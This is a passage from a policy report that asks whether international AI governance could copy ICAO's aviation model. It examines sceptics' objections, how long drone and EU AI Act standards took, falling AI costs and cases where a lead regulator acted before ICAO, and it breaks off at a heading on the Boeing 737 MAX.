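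Lee and colleagues argued that this method is not enough for AI. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so they cannot list all its possible failures in advance. Testers often have no agreed right answer to check results against, and may have to show only that the model does no worse than the person or system it replaces. A supplier may also change its model without telling a company that has built a product on it, leaving the company with a safety case for a system it no longer uses.

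There is also less agreement about what an AI evaluation should test than about airworthiness standards, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Governments could all adopt the same test and still disagree about whether passing it meant a model was safe.

In May, a commentary in Fortune (2026) made the broader complaint that much AI regulation focuses on how systems are built and tested rather than on what they do after release. This is a good objection to copying aircraft certification alone, but a weaker one to copying ICAO, whose standards also cover safety management and accident investigation.

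The political scientist Daniel Schiff doubts that AI rules can be as stable as aviation's. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026), he compared the governance of aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software, and described aviation's rules as "largely enduring, with occasional updates". The EU had spent years working on AI when generative AI became popular in late 2022, and it had to revise its approach in a hurry. Schiff wrote that since AI is arguably unlike earlier technologies, "we may have the least to learn from precedent".

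If he is right, sceptics cannot simply replace aviation with a better comparison. Schiff thought that AI governance currently looked most like the climate regime, in which countries share broad goals and choose their own policies. He also noted that most countries have missed their climate targets, which counts against that regime as a model. But he gave some evidence that institutions can adapt, noting that the EU changed its AI Act fairly quickly and several governments set up safety institutes.

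### Which nuclear objections also apply to aviation

Much of the sceptical case comes from critics of a different comparison, between AI and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that looked for lessons in nuclear history. These critics commonly object that AI is software and hard to detect, that it has many uses, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about the risks.

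One objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, that AI is harder to detect, also applies well to the aviation comparison. Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium, and that inspectors can find tiny traces of them. An airliner is also hard to hide when it lands at a foreign airport, whereas a copied AI model can sit on a server without anyone outside knowing.

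The objection that AI has many uses also applies to the comparison with aviation. ICAO could set standards without regulating air forces because the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. Civilian and military AI are harder to separate because a bank and a defence ministry can use the same model.

Other objections apply poorly to the aviation comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) described the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works because countries cannot easily get plutonium or enriched uranium elsewhere. AI has no equivalent, because people smuggle advanced chips, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. This is a problem for the International AI Organization, which might punish states by withholding chips, but not for the ICAO model in general, since ICAO has never relied on controlling the supply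 of aircraft parts.

AI Frontiers also argued that even an old, simple nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. That makes AI more like aircraft. The article recommended ICAO as one of the most appropriate models, so a sceptic who uses its criticism of nuclear governance needs a further argument to reject ICAO.

The role of private companies is also a weak reason to reject ICAO as a model. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by private firms. But private firms also build and fly most airliners, and industry bodies have observer seats on ICAO's Air Navigation Commission. The paper makes a better argument about politics. It found no appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and noted that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024,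 did not even mention an AI agency. Governments might be just as reluctant to create an ICAO for AI, although the Compact predates the AI companies' appeals for international coordination in 2026.

Disagreement about risk has probably also become a weaker objection. In 2023, Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. By June 2026, Amodei was citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Governments may still disagree about loss of control, but they have more common ground on cybersecurity than they did in 2023.

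### The Financial Action Task Force alternative

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks finance is a better model for governing AI than nuclear arms control. Wagman (2026) argued in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that banks, like AI developers, are competing private businesses whose failures can spread across borders. She did not discuss aviation.

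Wagman's plan would begin with shared commitments on risks that countries already agree on. These would become criteria for judging results, and independent panels from government and industry would assess whether states and companies met them. Those that did would gain trust, market access and cooperation, while the others would face growing disadvantages. An understanding between the United States and China would be essential, but she also wanted a wider coalition, such as the G20, to keep up the pressure.

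None of this would have to wait for a treaty. Wagman credited FATF with changing behaviour on a large scale without decades of ratification, and said that more than 120 countries had adopted the cryptocurrency framework she helped shape. An AI body set up this way could therefore start sooner than one that needed a founding treaty like ICAO's Chicago Convention. The advantage would shrink once both bodies were running, because amendments to ICAO's annexes don't need ratification either.

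Wagman expects fast change to make detailed technical rules obsolete within months, so she proposes judging results instead. For example, a criterion could require developers to prevent thieves from copying their most capable models, without naming a method of encryption. If attackers got better tools, the criterion would stay the same and developers would have to improve their defences.

But someone would still have to decide how much protection was enough. The panels would decide instead of the people drafting the rules, and a company might not know what would satisfy a panel until after its review. Wagman did not say how often panels would review each company. A panel that visited every few years could miss several generations of models.

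FATF also resembles ICAO more than its supporters might suggest. Ho and colleagues noted that both monitor whether jurisdictions adopt good regulations. The International AI Organization borrows from both. Wagman's proposal differs mainly in having panels assess companies as well as states, which would bring back the trade-secret problem that jurisdictional certification was meant to avoid.

The sceptical argument also weakens the finance comparison. Money resembles software in that it moves electronically and people use it for all kinds of purposes, but most large payments pass through banks, which governments license and can cut off. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't need to go through any similar institution.

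### Borrowing functions instead of institutions

Another response is to stop looking for a single institution to copy. After studying ICAO, FATF, the IAEA and several other bodies, Microsoft concluded that the functions AI governance needs matter more than which institution it resembles. It listed four functions: managing severe risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus and widening access to AI resources. ICAO is a precedent for setting standards, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for building scientific consensus, and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors threats to the world's financial system, for managing risks.

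Hatz found similar proposals among writers on nuclear governance. Some expected a "regime complex", in which several organisations have overlapping jobs and none is in charge of the others. Microsoft thought this suited the present better than a new ICAO, because states were more willing to make formal treaties at the end of the Second World War. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also praises ICAO's combination of standards, audits and accident investigation, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

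Dividing the work would let each part change at its own pace. A scientific panel could report on new capabilities every few months, while a standards body left basic definitions alone for years. Afina and Lewis suggested learning from the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its radio rules at conferences held every three or four years. An AI body would need a much shorter cycle. Afina and Lewis also recommended a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's, with products launched in stages. Regulators could then learn from a limited release before allowing a wider one.

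The drawback of separate bodies is that someone has to coordinate their work. If the scientific panel found that models had become much better at designing pathogens, a separate standards body would have to notice and act. ICAO's procedure already sends its experts' work to the Council that votes on standards.

Schiff summarised earlier research suggesting that decentralised institutions may respond better to particular needs and be less vulnerable to a single failure, but that a central one can be cheaper and easier to take part in. A country with three AI specialists would struggle to send them to five organisations. Governments and companies could also choose whichever body was most lenient. A large developer like Microsoft might prefer several bodies to one strong regulator, which is a reason for some caution about its advice.

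### Using aviation for one job at a time

Supporters of the aviation comparison can accept many of these differences and still find it useful. Hatz argued that a historical analogy can supply concepts, or show what will not work, even when the two technologies are not very alike. For instance, if import bans on unsafe software turned out to be unenforceable, that would be a reason to avoid relying on them, but the way ICAO's panels draft standards could still be a useful example.

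Incident reporting is a good candidate for borrowing from aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, compares AI with finance, medicines and aviation, and finds aviation most informative about reporting. It draws on a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act. The proposal would separate reports from legal liability, so that companies had less to fear from making them, and would have independent authorities investigate. Neither change requires AI systems to be rare, visible or certified by type.

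Even here, the borrowed rules would need adapting. Everyone can recognise a plane crash, but *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is normal or a worrying anomaly, so regulators would have to define a reportable incident more carefully. Companies would also need the habit of reporting honestly, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that managers cannot simply deploy a safety culture as a tool.

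Audits of national regulators look fairly easy to transfer to AI. Whatever kind of model a regulator oversees, an auditor can check whether it has qualified staff and the legal power to block a release. Certification is harder to transfer, but Lee and colleagues still designed safety case templates, which developers would keep updating with results from tests and real-world monitoring.

Comparing several industries also makes it less likely that a lesson depends on something peculiar to aircraft. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* examines nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation for shared features of risk management. A practice that works in all four is more likely to work for AI than one that works only in aviation.

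Sceptics can still fairly reply that ICAO's functions depend on one another. Its audits have more force because other governments can restrict airlines from countries with poor oversight. An AI body could copy the audits and get much weaker results if nobody acted on them. Aviation's safety record is therefore evidence for the whole system, and supporters who borrow only one part cannot assume the same benefits.

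The comparison may also become less useful as AI improves. Amodei, who wants regulation like the FAA's for now, wrote that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons. Governments might then want stricter controls than ICAO was designed to provide.

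## How long standards take in aviation and in AI

A global AI body would be of little use if its rules were out of date before they applied. Supporters of an ICAO for AI hope to avoid this, while people who would let leading states act first think a small group would be quicker. Nobody can test either claim on a global AI body, because none exists. ICAO, however, has dealt with new technology for eight decades, and the dates of its decisions show which parts of the process take longest.

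### Recognition, drafting and application

The *lag* of a standard is the time between a technology appearing and an international standard for it applying. It has three parts:

- *Recognition* runs from when people start using the technology to the first formal proposal for a standard.
- *Drafting* runs from the proposal to adoption.
- *Application* runs from adoption to the date when states should be following the standard.

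For the hypothetical cockpit standard, drafting took 24 months and application took eight. The example began with the proposal, so it includes no time for recognition.

ICAO's figure of about two years covers drafting alone, and even drafting times vary considerably. The Council of the European Union's briefing for EU governments, *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026), lists ICAO's letters consulting its members on pending amendments, with the year in each letter's number. In 2023, ICAO consulted states on a clearer definition of area navigation, which lets aircraft fly direct routes instead of from beacon to beacon. The ICAO Council was not due to adopt the change until March 2026. In 2025, ICAO consulted states on revised rules for sending data between aircraft and the ground, and that revision reached the same Council session.

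Recognition is the hardest part to measure because a technology rarely has a clear first day of use. The safest starting point is usually the date ICAO first assigned the work to a group of experts.

### Satellite navigation and drones

The table shows how long standards took for two technologies, counting from that date. ICAO has moved faster after some accidents, but no disaster pushed it to hurry when these technologies arrived. A new AI capability might also arrive without one.

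| Subject | Group starts work | Adoption | Application | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | 1983 | About 2001 | About 2001 | About 18 years |
| Drones: first general rules | April 2007 | March 2012 | November 2012 | 5½ years |
| Drones: pilot licences | April 2007 | March 2018 | November 2022 | 15½ years |
| Drones: operating standards | April 2007 | March 2024 | November 2030 (proposed; originally November 2026) | 23½ years |

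Satellite navigation shows that an early start does not guarantee an early standard. ICAO recognized the technology early, setting up a special committee to study future air navigation systems in 1983, when the US Global Positioning System was still being built. GPS did not become fully operational until 1995. For much of the 18 years after 1983, there was no finished system to write a standard for, so it would be unfair to attribute all of that time to slow drafting.

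Drones are a better test, because companies and armed forces were already flying them while ICAO was writing its standards. The standards for what ICAO calls remotely piloted aircraft systems are mainly for large drones that cross borders and fly on instruments, under air traffic control, in the same airspace as airliners. National law covers small camera drones that stay within one country.

### From the first meeting to the first rule

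By 2007, international treaties had restricted pilotless aircraft for decades. The 1944 Chicago Convention barred them from flying over another state without its special permission, and a 1929 amendment to an earlier treaty contained a similar ban.

In April 2005, the Air Navigation Commission asked ICAO's staff to consult selected states and organisations about civil drones. Experts met in Montreal in 2006 and in Florida in January 2007. At the second meeting they concluded that ICAO did not yet need new standards, because technical bodies in the United States and Europe were already writing specifications. They wanted ICAO to coordinate the work and get everyone using the same terms. Part of the early delay was therefore deliberate, and probably sensible.

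The Commission approved a study group in April 2007. UAS Vision, a drone news site, lists the group's members as 18 states, two European aviation agencies and nine international organisations, including NATO. The group first had to decide which aircraft to cover, and in 2009 it dropped fully autonomous aircraft and kept only those with a remote pilot, because it thought no others could safely share airspace with crewed aircraft. In March 2011, ICAO published a circular explaining which issues the annexes would have to cover.

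A year later the ICAO Council adopted the first standards, which applied from 15 November 2012. According to UAS Vision, an international drone flight needed a certified aircraft, a licensed pilot and a certified operator. The rules applied even if someone drove the drone across a border in a van and launched it on the other side.

Application of the standards took only eight months. They called for three documents but didn't give states detailed international rules for issuing them, and those rules took far longer to write.

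### Three documents, three timetables

ICAO had only a study group on drones until November 2014, when it created a full panel. *ICAO Tackles International Standards for Unmanned Aircraft*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reported that the Commission gave the panel about 50 tasks. In 2015, ICAO published the first edition of its drone manual, which gave states some guidance while they waited for standards.

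The drone pilot licence came first. ICAO's *Amendment No. 175*, dated 7 March 2018, added it to the annex on personnel licensing. Drafters could not just copy the rules for airline pilots, because candidates have to understand the radio link between pilot and aircraft, what to do when it fails, and how the drone detects and avoids other traffic.

Drafting the licence took three years and four months from the panel's creation, which is not much slower than ICAO's usual pace. The licence did not apply until 3 November 2022, four years and eight months later, because states needed time to set up training and examinations. ICAO's *Approval of Amendment 6 to the PANS-TRG* (2018) gives the same start date for its training procedures for remote pilots.

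The wait was probably also long because much else was missing. In 2018, ICAO had no detailed standards for the aircraft these pilots would fly. It adopted airworthiness requirements for remotely piloted aeroplanes and helicopters, along with the first standards for the control link, in 2021, according to its list of amendments for that year. A state could therefore be ready to license pilots before it had the other two documents to go with the licence.

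The operator's certificate came last, as part of a new set of operating standards. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV* reported that about 15 panels and other expert groups took part in the consultation, which ran to eight rounds. As the number of groups shows, drones affect almost everyone who writes aviation rules, so they were harder to standardize than a single piece of equipment such as a transponder, which mostly concerns surveillance specialists.

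standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations* gives the date of adoption as 18 March 2024 and the original application date as 26 November 2026. In April 2024, ICAO announced that the "basic building blocks" for regulating international drone flights were in place.

### Why ICAO postponed the operating standards

The drone panel was meeting in the week of the vote. Diotalevi (2025), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, wrote that the panel's chair acknowledged poor project management. The panel was still working on rules and manuals for air traffic management, control links, collision avoidance and airports, and could not finish them in time for 2026.

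ICAO moved the application date to November 2028 to give states a clearer and more complete set of rules. The panel then had to finish everything by October 2025 because, according to Diotalevi, standards usually took three years to get through the Commission and the Council. That figure seems to include the wait before a standard applies, since October 2025 to November 2028 is about three years.

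The panel missed that deadline by five months, approving the last standards in March 2026, according to the next year's *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026). The Commission recommended postponing the start date to November 2030 because of how much it had to review. The EU briefing proposed that European states support the postponement in the ICAO Council so that the operating standards would start at the same time as the remaining drone rules.

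If the new date holds, the operating standards will apply six years and eight months after their adoption. Most of that time is for drafting, not for states to adapt to a finished rule, because the standards make little sense without others that the Commission and Council have yet to approve.

Diotalevi blames the delays partly on how the panel worked. Its members are volunteers nominated by states and international organisations, and the full panel meets only twice a year. The air traffic controllers' federation, which Diotalevi represents, had repeatedly asked for a check on how the drone rules would fit the rest of the aviation system. In 2023 the panel agreed to review its assumptions regularly, but it did not do so. In 2024 it declined to set up groups to analyse hazards, because it had too few people and thought the work might be outside its mandate.

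ICAO's staff also turned down requests to bring in other panels to help define the performance that a control link must achieve, which was a central problem. They feared that people unfamiliar with drones would slow the work down. A special team later had to meet every week to check the separate packages for gaps and contradictions. If Diotalevi is right, keeping the other panels out made the work take longer.

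Diotalevi is not a neutral source, having spent years asking for checks that the panel did not want. But two facts support the main complaint. The panel eventually created the special team, and ICAO postponed the standards so that the rules would be more complete.

Some of the delay also came from problems that nobody could have solved quickly:

- **Distance between aircraft.** A controller's instruction takes longer to have an effect when the pilot has to pass it to the aircraft over a radio link. The panel had assumed that controllers could treat drones like any other traffic. In 2026 experts were still checking this, and Diotalevi thought that drones might need more space around them, especially near airports.
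- **Interception.** When a military jet intercepts an airliner, the two crews rely heavily on visual signals. A drone has no crew on board to see them, and its collision-avoidance system might steer it away from the jet. The panel agreed to set up a task force on this in June 2020, and other panels later asked it for a safety assessment.

Standards on subjects other than drones have also had unrealistic dates. ICAO's *Order of Business for the Third and Fourth Meetings* (2026) lists "SARPs Applicability Dates Challenges" (SARPs are standards and recommended practices) as the first item on the ICAO Council's agenda for 25 March. The EU wanted ICAO to identify practical problems earlier and assess the impact of new standards more thoroughly before choosing a date. That would probably lengthen drafting, with the aim of avoiding surprises later.

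The drone case is most relevant to AI proposals whose parts depend on one another. The International AI Organization would need rules for licensing developers, models and data centres, and a way to judge each country's regulator. A delay in one could hold up the others, as the missing drone rules did. A common form for reporting AI incidents would depend on much less, so 23 years is a poor guide to how long it would take.

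### AI inside aviation

ICAO also has to decide what to do about AI in aviation. Airlines and airports use AI to schedule crews and allocate gates, and air traffic services use it to forecast demand and spot possible conflicts between flights.

Singapore and Thailand, with support from Canada, China and South Korea, raised the subject before the Assembly met in September 2025. In their ICAO paper, *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025), they asked ICAO to set up a way to work with other UN agencies, standards bodies, industry and universities, and to study how aviation uses AI around the world and where oversight falls short. They also asked for each of its panels to consider what AI means for its own field, and for its staff to start writing basic guidance, such as a circular or manual.

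The paper mentioned new standards only as something that might follow "if needed". ICAO was still at what this report calls the recognition stage, because nobody had yet proposed the text of a rule.

ICAO does not appear to have adopted any standard specifically for AI. The 2025 paper warned that states might adopt conflicting practices without ICAO guidance, which suggests that even basic guidance was lacking. None of the 13 annex amendments described in the EU briefing as due before the ICAO Council in March 2026 was about AI. Even if a state had proposed a standard on the day the Assembly closed, 3 October 2025, adoption would typically come two years later, in October 2027.

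An aircraft with AI software on board still has to meet the ordinary airworthiness standards. The sponsors wanted to begin with guidance because they thought it would help states take a similar approach early on "without regulatory pressure". ICAO's circular on drones likewise came a year before its first drone standards. But ICAO, with its expert panels, budget and 80 years of practice, was still asking for a study of AI in 2025, when the industry was already using it. A new AI body would first have to set up its own panels.

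### How long AI standards have taken

AI standards bodies have a much shorter record than ICAO. The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, six years after they created their joint committee on AI. Six years is an upper limit on the drafting time, because the committee was also working on other standards.

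The standard had almost no application lag, since it is voluntary and companies could use it as soon as it came out. But no company has to use it unless a law or a customer requires it. On the five-year cycle that Fort described, the next version would come out around the end of 2028.

The European Union has tried to connect technical standards to binding law, and the standards have delayed the law. Its AI Act places extra duties on *high-risk* systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control. The Act states these duties in general terms, and *harmonised standards*, written by European standards bodies, are meant to supply the detail. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

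Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, about two years after the Act became law. But the standards were not ready, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until they were. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that companies would then have had a transition period, with 2 December 2027 as the final deadline for most of the systems listed above.

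The EU settled on that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the duties for these systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, while some other high-risk systems have until 2028. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which made the change, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

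The law firm COBALT, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes the postponement to the fact that harmonised standards, official guidelines and arrangements for checking compliance were unfinished. The missing standards may not have been the only reason, because the regulation also eased the requirements for some businesses. Still, the duties would have been hard to enforce when companies had no agreed way to show they were meeting them.

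The EU's timetable for AI closely resembles ICAO's for drones. The ICAO Council adopted its operating standards for drones in 2024 for use from November 2026, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 with high-risk duties due in August 2026. Both had to postpone because the supporting rules were late.

The EU case is also evidence against expecting a smaller group to be much faster. The EU has 27 members, a permanent staff and the power to make binding law, and its standards bodies did not have to persuade China or the United States. Ten AI institutes writing voluntary documents would have an easier job, but they would face the same technical question of what evidence is good enough to show that a system is safe.

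### How much AI changes in 32 months

Whether these delays matter depends on how fast AI changes. One measure of that speed is how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared the cheapest ways to reach particular scores on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year.

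If an AI standard took as long as the cockpit standard, the cost of running a given task would fall 169-fold (13 × 13) over the 24 months of drafting. It would fall another 5.5-fold over the eight months before the standard applied, for a total of about 930-fold. A task that cost $1,000 to run when someone proposed the standard would cost about $1 when it applied.

That assumes the trend holds, but something similar has already happened. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents. The cost had fallen 725-fold in less time than ICAO typically takes to adopt a standard.

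Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest just after models first reach a given level, at about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. The total fall over 32 months depends heavily on which rate is used.

| Assumption | Fall per year | Fall over 32 months |
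|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | About 930-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, high estimate | 10-fold | About 460-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, low estimate | 5-fold | About 70-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, abilities already two years old | 4.7-fold | About 60-fold |

The slowdown helps less than it seems to, because a standard for dangerous capabilities would probably cover abilities that models had only just acquired, and the price of those falls fastest. If the rate slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years and then stayed there, the price would fall about 1,000-fold over 32 months, slightly more than at the average rate.

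Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to real work, and Roodman and Bye warned against treating their numbers as exact. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies have been losing money, so investors' subsidies, rather than better technology, may explain some of the fall in price. A malicious user would benefit from the low price either way, but a subsidised price could rise again.

Long extrapolations are even less reliable. ICAO took five and a half years to produce its first drone rules. A 13-fold annual fall would compound to more than a millionfold over that period, and it would be unwise to plan around that number.

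The figures also measure the cost of running a model, whereas Ho and colleagues' slower estimate, of about tenfold every two years, was for the cost of training one. The difference matters when choosing a rule, because cheaper training lets more companies build a dangerous model, while cheaper running lets more people use one that already exists. A standard that requires developers to test models before release could still work fairly well after a 930-fold fall in running costs, but one that left some capability unregulated because only large companies could afford it would probably be obsolete before it took effect.

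### Rules that do not depend on capability

Supporters of an ICAO for AI can reply, much as Wagman does, that a rule ages quickly only if it refers to something that changes quickly. A duty to report serious incidents, or to have outsiders check a company's safety tests, would make as much sense after a 930-fold fall in costs as before. The EU's high-risk duties depend on what people use a system for, so software that screens job applicants remains high-risk even if it becomes cheaper to run.

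Aviation partly supports this reply. The 2012 drone rules required a certificate for the aircraft, a licence for the pilot and a certificate for the operator, without specifying any particular design. Drones changed a great deal over the next 12 years, but when ICAO adopted the operating standards in 2024, it described its framework in terms of the same three documents.

But a rule that lasts can still arrive late. The general drone requirement took five and a half years, and states are still waiting for some of the detail they need to apply it. The EU's duties were also general, and companies could not easily follow them without the standards. For AI, a general rule might leave out details such as which tests to run and what score is too high, which are the parts most likely to become outdated quickly.

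General rules also contain assumptions that new technology can overturn. ICAO's drone standards name no model of aircraft, but they assume that each one has a human pilot. The study group made that choice in 2009, when it set aside autonomous aircraft. If aircraft that fly themselves become common on international routes, a rule about pilots' licences will not cover them. An AI standard that required a person to approve each important step in a model's development would have the same problem if AI systems came to do most of that work.

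## Whether international rules depend on a lead regulator

When ICAO's drone experts met in 2007, technical bodies in the United States and Europe were still writing their own specifications, so ICAO had no finished national rules to copy. That may be one reason the work took so long. People who want leading states to write AI rules first make the broader claim that ICAO acts once a lead regulator has already acted. A *lead regulator* is a national or regional authority whose rules others copy, such as the FAA or the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

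If international rules depend on a lead regulator, that regulator's rules should come before ICAO's and resemble them. Much of aviation's history fits this pattern. But ICAO has sometimes been slow even with a lead regulator, and other countries have sometimes suffered from relying on one.

### Twin-engine flights over the ocean

If a twin-engine airliner loses one engine over the ocean, the other has to carry it to a runway. In the early 1950s, ICAO recommended that no aeroplane fly more than 90 minutes from an airport unless it could complete the route with two engines failed, which a twin could not do. Most countries set a stricter limit of 60 minutes for twins, or about 400 nautical miles. This kept twins off direct routes across the oceans.

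ICAO's *EDTO Foundation* (2019), a training course, attributes the caution to piston engines, which failed up to 100 times as often as modern jet engines and became less reliable at higher power. Large jet engines were as reliable as small ones, so the old limits made less sense once manufacturers were building big twin-engine jets.

In 1985, the FAA issued guidance that let approved airlines fly twin-engine aircraft up to 120 minutes from an airport. An airline had to show that its engines and maintenance made a failure unlikely, and that its crews could still reach a suitable airport if one happened. The FAA raised the limit to 180 minutes in new guidance dated 30 December 1988, according to its *AC 120-42B* (2008).

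The ICAO Council adopted its own provisions on 25 March 1986, and they applied from 20 November that year. These dates come from ICAO's official list of amendments to Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft. The training course dates the first standards to 1984, and SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations* to 1985, but the official list is the most reliable source.

ICAO and the FAA were probably working on the problem at the same time. The gap between the FAA's publication and ICAO's standard is too short for ICAO to have simply followed the FAA. ICAO typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into a standard, so its work had probably begun before the FAA published anything. The official list gives "a proposal by a State" as one origin of the amendment, without naming the state.

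Some other countries had been more permissive than the United States. According to Australian Aviation's *ETOPS Comes of Age*, some foreign airlines were already flying twin-engine aircraft under ICAO's 90-minute guideline before 1985, while the few airlines with FAA approval to exceed 60 minutes were limited to 75 minutes. The FAA's main contribution was a method for deciding which airlines could safely fly further.

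Later changes are better evidence of copying. The FAA allowed flights more than 180 minutes from a diversion airport in 2007, EASA followed in 2010, and ICAO adopted its version in March 2012. The FAA's new rules also covered aircraft with three or four engines, while EASA's covered only those with two. ICAO chose the wider American scope. It still needed what SKYbrary calls "many years of discussion", even with two finished models to choose from.

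### Collision-avoidance equipment

Collision-avoidance equipment warns pilots that another aircraft is too close and tells them to climb or descend. It sends signals to the transponders on nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance and closing speed. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time left, which is 30 seconds for two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots. If both carry the equipment, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

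The FAA's history of the system describes the work that came before any rule. Manufacturers built several versions in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that these would cause too many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace. These versions also worked only if both aircraft carried them. In 1981, the FAA chose a design that used the transponders most aircraft already had.

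Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the display hidden from the pilots, and an improved version for about 1,200 hours in 1987 with the display visible. United and Northwest then flew a combined total of about 4,500 more hours. The FAA predicted in its safety studies that the equipment would cause a few near-collisions but reduce the total by more than 90 percent.

In 1987, before all of these trials had finished, Congress passed a law requiring the equipment on some American and foreign aircraft in US airspace. The law followed a 1986 collision between an airliner and a private aircraft over Cerritos, California. The FAA's 1989 rule required the equipment on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991, a deadline Congress later extended to the end of 1993.

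Because the law covered foreign aircraft, it had effects far beyond the United States. A European airline that flew to New York had to fit the equipment, and the same aircraft then carried it on flights to Asia. Some foreign airlines also equipped their short-haul fleets voluntarily. In 1995, European governments agreed to require the equipment from 2000, and Argentina, Australia, Chile, Egypt, India and Japan also required it.

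ICAO adopted its first provisions on carrying the equipment in February 1996 and extended them in March 1998. Carriage became compulsory worldwide on 1 January 2003, about 15 years after the American law. The FAA attributes the worldwide requirement partly to the collision of a Saudi and a Kazakh aircraft over India in November 1996. The collision probably strengthened the case for it, but ICAO had adopted its first provisions nine months earlier.

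A lead regulator can get an international rule started and later fall behind it, as the United States did. In 2003, ICAO already required a more recent version of the software than many American aircraft were using. Mainly European research after 2000 then led to an improved version, which was approved in 2008. According to a later FAA presentation, ICAO required that version on new aircraft from 2014 and on existing ones from 2017.

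### Pressure over aircraft emissions

ICAO can also act to stop a regulator whose rules other states dislike. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, developed countries were to work through ICAO to limit aviation's greenhouse gases, but eleven years later ICAO still had no binding scheme. Microsoft's chapter on ICAO recounts that the EU grew impatient and extended its own emissions trading scheme to foreign airlines.

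A 2008 EU law required airlines, from 2012, to have an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to or from Europe. On a flight from Beijing to Frankfurt, that included emissions over China and Russia. Many countries objected, including China and the United States, and Congress passed a law allowing the US government to forbid American airlines to take part. In late 2012, the EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents to give ICAO time to find an alternative.

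ICAO's Assembly agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in 2016. Airlines pay for reductions elsewhere to make up for emissions above a baseline, rather than having to hold an allowance for every tonne. Bailey reported in *ICAO Urges Greater CORSIA Cooperation among Member States* that 126 states were taking part in the voluntary phase, which runs to the end of 2026. China and Russia declined to commit to that phase, arguing that the targets would unfairly penalise developing countries. The scheme becomes compulsory for most international flights in 2027.

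ICAO therefore adopted a scheme after the EU acted, but it differed from the EU's. The EU's threat gave other governments a reason to negotiate, and they negotiated a scheme they preferred. The EU has kept up the pressure by threatening to bring back its own scheme if CORSIA falls behind schedule.

| Subject | Lead regulator acts | ICAO decides | ICAO's rule applies | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
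| Twin-engine flights up to 120 minutes from an airport | FAA guidance, 1985 | March 1986 | November 1986 | 1 to 2 years |
| Twin-engine flights beyond 180 minutes | FAA rules, 2007 | March 2012 | November 2012 | 5 to 6 years |
| Collision-avoidance equipment | US law, 1987 | February 1996 and March 1998 | January 2003 | 15 years |
| Aircraft emissions | EU law, 2008 | October 2016 | January 2027 | 18 years |

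The fastest changes let airlines do something profitable, while the slowest required them to spend money. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but this one seems plausible. Compulsory safety tests for AI models would also cost money, so an American or European law requiring them might take many years to become a global one.

The table also includes only subjects on which ICAO eventually acted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States imposed its own screening rules on foreign airlines, and other countries introduced theirs, so airlines still face different national systems. Sometimes national regulators follow ICAO instead. When ICAO adopted a standard on aircraft engine emissions, the Environmental Protection Agency copied it into US regulations.

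### The Boeing 737 MAX and the cost of dependence

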